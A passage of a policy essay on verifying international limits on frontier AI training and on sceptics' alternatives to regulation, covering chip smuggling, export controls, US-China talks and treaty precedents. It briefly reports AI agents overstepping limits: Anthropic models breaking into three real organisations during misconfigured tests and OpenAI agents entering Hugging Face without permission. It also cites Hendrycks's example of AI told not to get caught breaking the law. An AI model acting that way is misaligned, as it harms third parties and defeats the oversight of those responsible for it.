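Smuggling is the most obvious way to keep chips off a register. Grunewald and Fist (2025) of the Center for a New American Security, a think tank, estimated in *Countering AI Chip Smuggling Has Become a National Security Priority* that smugglers had brought between 10,000 and several hundred thousand AI chips into China in 2024. Their median estimate was 140,000, close to the number in the worked example. The range is wide because smuggling is secret. The chips were presumably spread among many buyers, but an agreement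 based on a count of chips would still start with a large error.

A developer can also spread training over several sites. Google said in 2023 that it had trained its largest Gemini model across multiple data centres. The sites must keep exchanging updates to the model, which takes very fast connections. But a Google DeepMind team found that year that small language models could learn about as well when their machines communicated 500 times less. If this works for frontier models, ten sites of 20 megawatts could replace one of 200 megawatts. Inspectors would then have more sites to find, but also more chances of finding at least one.

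Reinforcement learning makes training harder to detect, because much of it consists of a model attempting tasks, which looks to an outside monitor very like a model serving customers. Inspectors enforcing an agreement that limited training but not deployment would need logs from inside the data centre to tell the two apart.

Better algorithms reduce the hardware a cheat must hide. If the computation needed for a given capability falls by a factor of $r$ each year, a hidden cluster with a share $s$ of the necessary chips can reproduce today's frontier in the same running time after

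$$T = \frac{\ln(1/s)}{\ln r}$$

years. With algorithms three times more efficient each year, a secret cluster with 1 percent of the chips would be enough after 4.2 years. That is about 1,450 chips and 2 megawatts, which is close to undetectable from the air. A limit on computing power can therefore hold for some years, but it gets weaker unless research into efficiency slows as well.

### Export controls

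The United States already uses chips as a point of control without any other country's agreement. It has restricted sales of the best AI chips to China since October 2022. Chhabra (2025), who works on national security policy at Anthropic, told a Senate committee that chips and the tools to make them were the "single most significant, controllable factor" that could let China close the gap. Anthropic also claims that democracies hold a substantial lead in computing power. It competes with Chinese developers and so has an interest in these controls, but its account of why chips matter is close to that of Sastry and colleagues.

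For years the controls had a large loophole, because a Chinese company that could not buy a chip could rent one in a data centre in another country. A rule that took effect on 19 November 2026 tries to close it, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026). Suppliers now need a licence if they know that chips are going to a data centre anywhere in the world that will give a company from China or another arms-embargoed country more than 12 million units of "total processing performance". The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026) cites an estimate that this equals about 750 H100 or H200 chips.

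At the speed assumed above, 750 chips would take about 53 years to train a model like Grok 4, so the threshold is low enough to rule out frontier training at a single site. It is less effective against somewhat older kinds of model. The Chinese developer DeepSeek reported using 2.8 million chip-hours to train its V3 model of December 2024, which 750 similar chips could supply in about five months. A company might also rent just under the limit in several places, so the rule counts sites together if they share resources or balance workloads as a unified whole, according to Katten's *Commerce Department Releases New Export Rules For Advanced AI Chips* (2026).

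The rule also creates some of the procedures that a treaty would need. Suppliers must keep records of how data centres check their customers, and if a data centre refuses to provide this information, the law presumes that the supplier knew of a forbidden use. National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026) notes that chips already installed abroad can need a new authorisation if their use changes. Shipments to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil also need a licence, though American companies there are exempt if they report every month. Malaysia's trade minister has separately said that data centres there will have to disclose their chip imports and power use, according to The Vanguard USA. These records are far from an international registry, but they cover the countries where a registry's operators would be most likely to lose track of chips.

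They also weaken the claim that regulated developers will leave. A frontier company that moved its headquarters from California to Singapore would lose the exemption for American firms and would need the US government's permission to import chips. Koonin's warning that dissatisfied developers could relocate is more convincing for a start-up than for a company that needs 145,000 closely monitored chips.

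The rule may not survive in its present form. WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026) notes that the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) used to advise that renting out computing power was not an export. BIS had also supported a bill to give it authority over remote access, apparently because it thought it needed the legislation. A data-centre operator could cite both facts in court to challenge the rule. BIS's announcement (2026) says the rule was "written by and at the direction of" the Treasury and the National Security Council, which WilmerHale reads as a sign that the agencies disagreed about whether to issue it.

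The controls do not cut China off either. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said in November that China could still buy Nvidia's H200, a second-tier chip, with a licence but had ordered few. In The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, he attributed the low orders to China's efforts to build its own chip industry, which he thought was probably many years behind. If that industry catches up, the United States will lose the power to exclude Chinese developers, and any register based on sales by Nvidia and TSMC will not include the chips those developers use.

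Export controls give the United States something to offer in a negotiation. Rob Wiblin, who hosts the podcast of the careers charity 80,000 Hours, thinks the new Congress probably has majorities in both parties for stronger controls and more action against smuggling, and that these would help if the United States ever wanted a treaty. But export controls also give China a strong reason to develop a separate supply chain whose output foreigners can't count, and an agreement would be easier to verify before that happens.

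### The objection that the other side won't stop

Even perfect verification won't bring a government into an agreement it doesn't want. On 13 September 2026, the day after Amodei called for pacing, Trump told reporters that the United States led China and that "whoever wins with AI wins". *Trump rejects AI slowdown days after CEOs called for it* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that Trump allowed for some guardrails but blamed "negative forces" for raising things he said would not happen. The slogan reflects a serious objection, that if AI decides which country is strongest, a state that slows down while its rival carries on may lose permanently.

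Amodei largely concedes this. In January he thought slowing down was fundamentally impossible because autocracies would continue without limit, according to Puel's *Dario Amodei appelle à ralentir le développement de l'IA (texte intégral)* (2026). By September he favoured slowing down, but he told CBS News that the "toughest dilemma" was what to do if China or other countries refused to join in. Infobae's *CEO de Anthropic culpó a China de ser el "dilema más difícil* (2026) adds that he saw the military uses of AI as a main reason for any country to refuse.

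His solution is for the United States to use part of its lead to make its own systems safe. In a 2025 interview with ChinaTalk, he imagined a two-year lead, of which six months could go to this work. Export controls would help by slowing China, so American companies would not have to race as hard. The reasoning is sound, but by his more recent estimate of the lead, six months would be at least half of it. Theft could remove the rest. Wiblin thinks it entirely possible that the Chinese government is already stealing the weights of American models, in which case better security would matter more than a slower pace.

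In *The Race to What?*, Bauschard (2026) agrees that the United States can't simply stop while China continues, but he doubts that a Chinese lead would be as decisive as Amodei fears. He asks which capabilities a country must lead in, by how much and for how long, and how a slightly better model would lead to military domination when factories, energy and alliances also matter. He adds that if AI did outweigh all of those, we would have little reason to assume that the United States would still control it. That last point is the best reply to Trump, because a country gains nothing by winning the race with a system it can't control.

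In July 2026, 1,134 employees of AI laboratories signed "Pacing the Frontier", a letter asking the US government to build the means to pace AI development. The government can create this capacity to slow down before it decides whether to use it. The letter is not evidence that China would agree to anything, and its signatories may not be representative of their colleagues. But most verification tools need years of work, so a president who waits for a crisis before ordering them will not have them in time.

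The race objection is strongest against a complete stop by one country. It is weak against rules that make AI development visible, or a delay shorter than that country's lead over its rivals. Its force against a mutual slowdown depends on the belief that the other side would cheat without being caught, so better verification weakens the objection.

### The US-China channel

After Trump and Xi Jinping met in Washington in September 2026, the United States and China set up a regular dialogue on the risks and benefits of AI and a channel for telling each other about AI incidents, but neither promised to limit what its companies build. The White House called the talks a "Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue" and the Chinese State Council called them an "AI Dialogue", according to ChinaTechNews' *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026). Before the summit, Trump had said he wanted to leave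 AI "exactly where it is" and that China agreed, while Xi spoke of keeping AI under human control, as Khaleej Times' *US, China to set up 'communication channel' for AI incidents* (2026) reported.

An incident channel needs more than an announcement by two leaders to work. Paul Triolo, a China specialist at the consultancy DGA-Albright Stonebridge, told VOA (*US, China plan AI incident channel*) that both governments would first have to make their own companies report serious incidents. They would then have to agree on how serious an incident must be before one side tells the other, and would probably need technical staff to handle the messages. He thought a likely trigger would be an AI agent that got into websites or other internet resources in either country without permission. OpenAI's agents did something similar to Hugging Face in July. Domestic disclosure laws like California's are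 therefore useful abroad too, because a government can only warn another about incidents it knows of.

The most visible result so far came when Trump and Xi met again, in Shenzhen on 19 November. Bessent said they had agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions that AI makes, and that no major military operation should start without a person. Xinhua, China's state news agency, was vaguer. According to Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026), it reported that Xi told Trump the two countries should prevent security risks and keep AI under human control. Udinmwen (2026), in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*, notes that neither government has explained how anyone would monitor compliance.

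The promise extends one that Xi and President Biden made in November 2024, that humans and not AI should decide on the use of nuclear weapons. Neither country gives up much by making it, because generals have their own reasons to want control of their weapons. But it is almost impossible to verify, since an outsider can't tell whether an officer considered a machine's recommendation or just approved it. Both countries would give up much more under an agreement on training, but it would be easier to verify because inspectors could count chips.

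Before he left for Shenzhen, Bessent had also wanted the two sides to share methods for testing advanced models, according to Mint's *Trump's Treasury Secretary*. That might be more valuable than the military pledge, because two governments that use the same tests can at least argue about the same results, and they would need common tests for any later agreement on capability. But Chris McGuire, a former National Security Council official, told a panel that the September outcome might already be close to the limit of what the relationship allows, because China is close enough to the United States in AI to believe it can catch up.

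### What China regulates and what it objects to

In August 2023, before the EU had finished its AI Act, China began requiring providers of public chatbots to register their algorithms and pass a security assessment. Censorship is a large part of the purpose, since the assessment checks, among other things, whether a model produces politically forbidden content. The same rules exempt organisations that develop a model without offering it to the Chinese public. China has therefore shown that it can control its AI companies, but its main rules for chatbots don't cover development before public release, which is when a frontier model becomes dangerous to other countries.

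China's government says it wants international cooperation, and in July 2025 it proposed a World AI Cooperation Organization, but it objects to American leadership of the effort. The *Global Times*, a newspaper that the Communist Party controls, called Amodei's plan an attempt to hold China back through "technological barriers and regulatory monopolies". Alberto quotes the passage in *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test*.

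This is propaganda, but it identifies a real weakness in the plan. Amodei wants to restrict China's chips, preserve the American lead and then ask China to join a slowdown. To Beijing, that looks like an offer to stay in second place permanently. A Chinese leader might accept if he thought advanced AI could escape everyone's control, or if the Americans offered something in return, such as access to chips under inspection. Amodei proposes only that democracies try to coordinate with authoritarian governments "to the extent this is possible". He regards embedded evaluators as the key to verifying any commitment. But China would be very unlikely to admit evaluators from an American nonprofit, and the United States would be just as unwilling to let Chinese evaluators into Anthropic.

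### Three precedents

Earlier attempts to control dangerous technology by treaty had very different results. Much of the difference came from whether the parties could check on one another, how many had to agree, and how much a party could gain by cheating.

| | Verification | Who had to agree | Value of cheating |
|---|---|---|---|
| Baruch Plan, 1946 | International ownership and inspection | Essentially two countries | Enormous |
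| Biological Weapons Convention, 1972 | None | Nearly every country | Uncertain |
| Montreal Protocol, 1987 | National reports, and measurements of the air | Nearly every country, but few producers | Small |

In June 1946 Bernard Baruch, the American representative, proposed to the United Nations that an international authority own or control all dangerous atomic work. The authority could inspect any country, and no country could veto punishments for violations. The United States would give up its bombs once the system was running. The Soviet Union replied that the Americans should destroy their bombs first. It also rejected the inspections and the loss of its veto, and it tested its own bomb in 1949.

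AI resembles this case most closely in its politics. Two rivals matter most, one is ahead, and each suspects that the other's plan would lock in an advantage or hide a programme. Checking compliance is technically easier than in 1946, when nobody could observe the Soviet Union from above. In 1972 the United States and the Soviet Union agreed to limit missiles without inspectors on the ground, by choosing limits on things that satellites could count. Satellites could also count data centres, but unlike missile silos, which have only one purpose, data centres contain chips with thousands of uses.

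The Biological Weapons Convention bans a class of weapons but does not provide for inspections. The Soviet Union signed it and then secretly built the largest biological weapons programme in history. An accidental release of anthrax from a military laboratory in Sverdlovsk killed more than 60 people in 1979, but Moscow blamed bad meat, and Russia admitted the programme only in 1992. Negotiators later spent six years on an inspection protocol. The United States rejected it in 2001, arguing that inspections would fail to catch cheats while exposing military and commercial secrets.

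Both parts of that argument will come up again with AI, because inspectors who can see how a model is trained can also learn how to copy it, and small projects are easy to hide among legitimate ones. Modifying an open model or testing a new algorithm on a few chips can be hidden much as work in a biology laboratory can. Frontier training is different because it needs a large facility. The convention's history suggests that a treaty on AI research without inspections would be worth little between countries that distrust each other.

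The Montreal Protocol phased out the chemicals that were destroying the ozone layer, and every member of the United Nations has ratified it. A handful of companies made most of the chemicals, and they were developing substitutes. Members could not trade in the chemicals with countries that stayed out, which made staying out expensive, and richer countries paid poorer ones to adapt. Cheating still happened. In 2018 scientists reported that emissions of CFC-11, a banned gas, had been rising for about five years. Other scientists traced much of the increase to eastern China. The authorities there cracked down, and emissions fell again.

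AI has the concentrated supply that made this possible, and a treaty could limit chip sales to countries that accept inspection, much as the protocol used trade restrictions. But refrigerators work just as well with a different coolant, while a country that gives up frontier AI has no substitute for it. It also took years to notice the CFC-11 emissions, which would be far too long for AI. AI resembles the Montreal case in its supply chain but the 1946 case in how much a country could gain by cheating, so citing only one of them can make a treaty seem either easy or hopeless.

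### A draft treaty

*Confronting Catastrophic Risk* (Druzin, Boute and Ramsden, 2025) argues that states already have a duty to regulate AI that might cause human extinction. It derives this duty from the right to life in human rights law and from the precautionary principle, which Bailey criticised in his reply to Musk. It also notes that the first binding treaty on AI, adopted by the Council of Europe in 2024, does not specifically address this danger. The argument could help a government that wants to act, but it would not reassure one that expects its rival to ignore the duty, as the Soviet Union ignored its duties on biological weapons.

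*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) is the full text of a proposed agreement centred on verification. It was published by researchers at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit that wants to halt the development of superintelligence. Members of a coalition led by the United States and China would ban training runs above $10^{24}$ operations and monitor those between $10^{22}$ and $10^{24}$. They would also register and supervise every cluster more powerful than 16 H100 chips.

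Those limits are very low. Sixteen H100s would take about five years to reach $10^{24}$ operations, so an unregistered cluster of that size could not do much harm by itself. But the 145,000 chips in the earlier example could reach the same limit in under five hours. If a country expelled the inspectors, it could start a frontier run at once and finish it in 100 days. The other members would have that long to respond, which is short for diplomacy but long enough to cut off chip supplies.

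The drafters admit that the political will for such an agreement does not yet exist. A deeper objection is that limits on chips are not enough. Because better algorithms would let a hidden cluster do more each year, the draft also bans research that would lead towards superintelligence or make the agreement harder to verify. That ban would oblige democracies to punish people for publishing mathematics. Breaches would also be hard to detect, because satellites cannot see research. A few good scientists with a dozen chips might make an important discovery, and other states would most likely learn of it from one of them. Whistleblowers are much safer in California than in a Chinese military laboratory, so the ban would probably bind the United States more tightly than China.

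The drafters' partial answer is that much of the past gain in efficiency seems to come from methods that help only at large scale, as Gundlach and colleagues found. Secret researchers could not test such methods on a dozen chips. If so, hidden research would be slow, and the 4.2 years in the earlier calculation would become considerably longer. Nobody knows by how much, since no government has ever tried to stop people from improving an algorithm.

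## What sceptics would do instead

Writers who doubt some or all kinds of regulation have suggested four alternatives: build good values into AI systems, strengthen society's defences, make developers pay for harm after it happens, or let companies compete freely and correct mistakes as they appear. A sceptic who recommends one of these has to show that it would work better than regulation under the same conditions, with slow lawmakers, competing developers, many users and states that distrust each other.

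### Building values into the machine

If an AI system reliably refused to do harm, its users would need much less policing. Wallach and Allen argued in *Moral machines* that engineers must give robots some ability to make moral decisions to keep people safe, even if full moral agency is a long way off. Wallach called this a practical necessity in *The Challenge of Moral Machines* (2009). The only alternative he offered was to stop autonomous systems from taking on more and more activities, so machine ethics is the only option left for a reader who thinks that is impossible.

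Wallach described two main methods. In a top-down approach, engineers give the machine an ethical theory or rules, such as Isaac Asimov's three laws of robotics. In a bottom-up approach, the machine learns from experience and gets rewards for good conduct. Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews' *Moral Machines* quotes the book's verdict that top-down theory is "computationally unworkable for real-time decisions". For example, a robot that tried to maximise everybody's welfare would have to predict the effects of each action on the whole world. The bottom-up approach was limited because the learning algorithms of 2009 couldn't match a small child. Wallach expected that engineers would have to combine the two methods and add social and emotional skills.

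Language models have made the combination much more practical. *Claude's Constitution* (Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues, 2026) describes, in some 80 pages, the values that Anthropic tries to train into its Claude models. It relies mostly on judgment rather than rules, because rules can't anticipate every situation and a narrow rule may teach the wrong lesson. For instance, a model that must always recommend professional help to unhappy users might learn that protecting itself matters more than helping people. The document keeps a few absolute prohibitions for cases where a mistake would be very harmful.

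The constitution doesn't replace human control, though. It tells Claude to prioritise not undermining human oversight over even its own ethics, because training is imperfect and any version of Claude might have harmful values. Somebody therefore still has to inspect and correct the model, and the public has to trust the company to do this properly.

Good values also don't help a machine that misunderstands its situation. When Anthropic's models broke into three real organisations during misconfigured tests in 2026, they may have mistaken their targets for part of the exercise. The constitution itself warns that training environments can be hard to tell from real use.

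The competition premise is a bigger problem. Hendrycks (2023), in *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans*, argues that even if some developers build altruistic AI, others will build less altruistic systems that outcompete it. He imagines a company that replaces the instruction "don't break the law" with "don't get caught breaking the law". The new instruction gives the company an advantage whenever breaking a law earns more than the expected penalty. Well-behaved AI can therefore compete if courts and regulators punish companies whose AI misbehaves, but a sceptic who considers such enforcement impractical can't rely on it. Hendrycks wants both better-designed motives for AI and institutions that encourage cooperation.

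Defenders of this approach can reply that safe systems are also better products. This is true when the harm would fall on the customer, since nobody wants an assistant that deletes their files, but less so when it would fall on a stranger. Lawfare adds a legal incentive, since a developer could argue in court that training a model in moral judgment was the most reasonable precaution, but warns that financial pressure pushes the other way. Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues accept that a wiser and better coordinated civilisation would probably develop AI with more caution and less commercial pressure. They call Anthropic's participation a bet that, if powerful AI is coming anyway, it is better to have developers focused on safety at the frontier.

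Geoffrey Hinton, a Nobel laureate and pioneer of neural networks, has proposed a more ambitious version. In August 2025 he said that companies should give AI "maternal instincts", because a mother is a rare example of a more intelligent being influenced by a less intelligent one, her baby (Fortune, 2025). According to The Decoder's *Geoffrey Hinton urges researchers to design AI with nurturing instincts*, he thinks countries would cooperate on this, since they all want AI that supports people rather than replacing them. That is plausible, because a government gains nothing from an AI that might turn on it, and could share a method for preventing this without giving up any lead it has in AI.

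BetaKit's *AI godfather Geoffrey Hinton says we must convince AI* reports that Hinton responds to the worry about less scrupulous developers by saying that caring AIs will protect people from rogue ones. This works only if the caring AIs are at least as powerful as the rogue ones, and nobody has shown how to train a maternal instinct into an AI. Hinton has also joined a call to ban the development of superintelligence, so he doesn't treat built-in values as a substitute for rules.

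### Making society more resilient

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, would rather prepare for capable AI to spread than try to contain it. In *Licensing is neither feasible nor effective for addressing AI risks* (2023), they argued that malicious developers would ignore a licensing law. A government could look for unlicensed training in data centres, but it would need ever more intrusive surveillance as training got cheaper. Between 2012 and 2019, the cost of training an image classifier of a given quality fell by a factor of 44.

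They also estimated that training Falcon, then one of the most capable open language models, would cost less than $1 million. It took 384 chips 60 days, which at the cloud prices they list comes to between $0.8 million and $2.3 million before bulk discounts. But Falcon was well behind the frontier models of the time, and training frontier models has since become far more expensive. As with compute thresholds, falling costs are mainly a problem for rules that target a fixed level of ability, not for supervision of the leading companies.

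They also objected that licensing would concentrate the market in a few companies. Thousands of products would then depend on the same few models and share their weaknesses, much as the many computers running Windows were once vulnerable to the same worms. A licence could be both unenforceable and a barrier to competition if honest companies obeyed it and criminals didn't.

In *AI as Normal Technology* (Knight First Amendment Institute, 2025), Narayanan and Kapoor propose resilience, which they define as acting before harm occurs so that a shock does less damage. They think defences belong mainly outside the model, because whether a request is harmful depends on facts the model doesn't have. A model asked to write a persuasive email, for example, has no information about whether the email is for marketing or for fraud. Spam filters, safer browsers and staff training can stop the fraud whether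 a person or a model wrote the message. They would guard against bioweapons by restricting dangerous materials and screening orders for synthetic DNA.

Sceptics also want defenders to have powerful AI. Hugging Face, for example, used an open model to analyse the July attack. Fortune's *Hugging Face turns to Chinese open source AI* (2026) identifies the model as GLM-5.2. Hugging Face complained that leading American models "cannot distinguish an incident responder from an attacker".

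The same attack counts against Narayanan and Kapoor's claim that catastrophic misalignment is speculative, which rests partly on the argument that an AI system would have to prove itself in minor tasks before anyone gave it access to important ones. Nobody gave OpenAI's agents access to Hugging Face. But Hugging Face did detect them, so the case also supports defending likely targets.

Resilience avoids two of the premises fairly well. It doesn't require anyone to recall a copied model, and a country can protect its own power grid whatever China does. The premise about slow and ignorant lawmakers is harder to avoid. Schools, hospitals and small government agencies often can't afford better security, so somebody else has to pay for it. Defenders also need some idea of which threats to expect, since a laboratory can't screen orders for a pathogen that nobody recognises as dangerous.

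Narayanan and Kapoor concede in *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention?* (Knight First Amendment Institute, 2026) that resilience requires action from many more people than restrictions do, and that the US government's record on it has been "underwhelming". Narayanan gave a more optimistic assessment in his slides for a World Bank conference, where he wrote of catastrophic risks that "we have work to do but we're on track".

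They reply that restrictions on access are even worse, because such restrictions depend on a single barrier. A theft or a cheaper training method could break it, leaving a society that had relied on it unprepared. In 2023 they thought licensing might gain a few years, but by May 2026 they thought keeping dangerous abilities from spreading would gain a few months at most. Better policymaking, by contrast, would also help with later technologies.

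Narayanan and Kapoor's 2026 essay was a response to the journalist Derek Thompson, who had argued in *The Big Question Lurking Beneath the AI Debate* (2026) that AI's dangers are unusual enough to justify extraordinary rules on what companies may sell, because even AI's developers don't know all the dangers in advance. They replied that an intervention needs a better justification the more it acts on predicted harm, burdens people who didn't cause the harm, or bypasses normal government procedures. Three weeks later the Commerce Department suspended Claude Fable 5, and the suspension arguably did all three. Narayanan and Kapoor had no such objection to voluntary testing before release, which they thought could give defenders time to prepare.

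Narayanan and Kapoor's policies don't depend entirely on their view of AI. *AI is not normal technology*, an essay on the forum LessWrong, calls that view deeply wrong but says the policies may be right, since attackers will keep improving whether or not defenders do. Narayanan and Kapoor are sceptical about controlling who can have powerful AI, but they support several rules for developers, including transparency requirements, incident reports and protection for whistleblowers.

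### Liability after harm

A court can award damages for harm that nobody predicted. Liability therefore avoids some of the difficulties that Carpenter and Ezell (2024), in *An FDA for AI?*, found with approving frontier models in advance, such as defining the product and handling deep uncertainty about its risks. It also gives developers a reason to use what they know about their own models, which is usually more than a regulator knows.

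Gabriel Weil, a law professor at Touro University, argues in *Tort Law as a Tool for Mitigating Catastrophic Risk from Artificial Intelligence* (2024) that developers of advanced AI should be strictly liable, so that a victim wouldn't have to prove carelessness. Ordinary damages still can't deter developers from risking the largest disasters, because no company could pay for them and there might be no survivors to bring a lawsuit. Weil therefore wants courts to add punitive damages when an AI system causes a smaller accident that could easily have been far worse.

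A simplified version of his idea shows how large these damages would have to be. Suppose a system has a probability $p_u$ of causing a disaster of size $H$ that nobody could compensate, and a probability $p_c$ of causing a smaller accident that reveals the same danger. The developer faces the full expected cost of the disaster if each smaller accident costs it an extra

$$D = \frac{p_u H}{p_c}.$$

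If the disaster would cost $10 trillion and has a one-in-a-million probability, and the accident has a one-in-a-thousand probability, then $D$ is $10 billion, which a few AI companies could pay. But if the court's estimate of $p_u$ could be ten times too high or too low, the right amount could be anywhere from $1 billion to $100 billion. Narayanan and Kapoor argue that estimates of AI's catastrophic risks have no firm basis and often differ by more than that. The objection that lawmakers don't know enough therefore applies to judges too.

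The scheme also relies on smaller accidents coming first, and on victims being able to trace them to a developer. The passenger who sued Air Canada knew which chatbot had misled him, but the victims of an engineered disease might never learn that its maker had used AI, let alone which model. A foreign developer with no assets in the country could also ignore a judgment against it.

Weil proposes compulsory insurance, which would make more money available to victims and give insurers a reason to assess each developer. That would help with moderately large accidents, but it may not work for the largest ones. In 1957 the US Congress had to limit nuclear reactor operators' liability after insurers refused to cover the worst case.

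Liability is a better answer to the competition premise, because expected damages reduce the gain from cutting corners, just as a fine does in the race models, and every developer within the courts' reach faces them. The economist Steven Shavell's *Liability for Harm versus Regulation of Safety* (1984) sets out when liability is enough. It works well when companies know much more about the risks than the government does, and when lawsuits are cheaper than constant supervision. Regulation works better when a company couldn't pay for the harm or would probably escape a lawsuit. A catastrophe caused by frontier AI could meet all of these conditions, except perhaps the one about lawsuits being cheaper, so Shavell's analysis favours using both liability and regulation.

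### Open competition

Adam Thierer would start with as few restrictions as possible. In *Permissionless Innovation* (2014), he argued that people should generally be free to try new technologies and business models, and that society can deal with most problems if they appear. His main example was the internet, which grew quickly after the American government decided in the 1990s not to make companies ask for permission.

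AI would still have some rules. Broughel, in *Rules for Robots*, uses Thierer's distinction between technologies that are "born free", in areas without regulation, and those that are "born captive", in areas that already have it. A medical AI system is born captive, since it has to satisfy the drug and device regulators. For AI that is born free, Broughel has some confidence in "regulation by markets", because a company that causes problems can lose money and its reputation. Reason (2023) adds the familiar objection that licensing favours big companies and makes regulatory capture more likely.

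Open competition doesn't require a treaty, policing of users or lawmakers who can predict the future. Its supporters accept the premise about competition because they expect rivalry to improve safety. That expectation is reasonable when customers can recognise an unsafe product and would themselves be harmed by it. The plan also depends on somebody being able to correct mistakes later.

The evidence that mistakes can be corrected later is mixed. Narayanan and Kapoor compare cars with social media. People can usually tell when a faulty car has caused an accident, though they took decades to expect manufacturers to be responsible for safety. Researchers still dispute what harm social media's recommendation algorithms do, and companies have copied one another's more compulsive feeds while regulators have been slow to respond. Some mistakes with AI would be even harder to correct, since nobody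 can recall a published model and a disaster might be irreversible.

Thierer replies that he makes an exception, accepting some precaution when a technology threatens harm that is tangible, immediate, irreversible and catastrophic. Broughel likewise writes that existential risks will probably need "special and potentially more aggressive solutions". So neither writer claims that governments should never act before harm occurs. They disagree with people like Amodei about whether frontier AI already qualifies for the exception. The requirement that harm be immediate is the most problematic, because a government that waits until a dangerous ability is in wide use will be too late to control it.

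### Comparing imperfect options

A rule can be partly practical, working against some developers and not others, or for a few months and not for ever. In a 1969 article, the economist Harold Demsetz criticised what he called the "nirvana" approach, in which economists found a flaw in a real market, compared that market with an ideal government, and concluded that the government should take over. Sceptics make the same mistake in reverse when they compare an imperfect licensing system with perfect defences or perfectly ethical machines.

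A numerical example makes the comparison easier. Suppose AI would cause an expected 100 units of harm with neither rules nor defences. A weak rule prevents 30 percent of the incidents, and good defences halve the damage from each one. The expected harm is:

| | No extra defences | Good defences |
|---|---|---|
| No rule | 100 | 50 |
| Weak rule | 70 | 35 |

If we could have only one, the defences would be the better choice. But with the defences in place, a rule that fails 70 percent of the time still removes 15 units, so it is worth having if its drawbacks are smaller than that benefit.

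The sceptic's best reply is that the rule and the defences may interfere with each other. Suppose the rule also keeps capable models from the people who protect hospitals and banks, so that the defences reduce the damage by only 20 percent. The expected harm with both is $70 \times 0.8 = 56$, more than the 50 with defences alone. With these numbers, the rule helps only if the defences still cut the damage by at least 29 percent. A rule that restricts a model's release should therefore let defenders use the model early.

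Rules can also supply what each alternative lacks:

| Alternative | What it lacks | A rule that would help |
|---|---|---|
| Built-in values | A way to know whether training worked | Independent tests of a model's behaviour |
| Resilience | Warning of new threats | Incident reports and early access for defenders |
| Liability | A traceable cause and enough money | Record-keeping and compulsory insurance |
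| Open competition | A way to prevent irreversible mistakes | Testing before anyone publishes the most capable models |

According to Stanford HAI, the incident reports that Guha and colleagues recommended, together with outside audits, would not require a drastic increase in the government's capacity. Brookings' *Licensing AI is not the answer but it contains the answers* argues that licensing is not enough by itself, especially if it applies only to the largest models.

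Narayanan and Kapoor observed in May 2026 that people who see AI as a normal technology and people who see it as an extraordinary danger agree on transparency, audits and legal protection for safety researchers. They added that the federal government had taken no concrete action on any of these. Congress still hadn't passed a law on them at the start of December, although the largest developers had promised to accept outside audits. Because the two groups agree on these measures, disagreement about superintelligence can't fully explain the delay.
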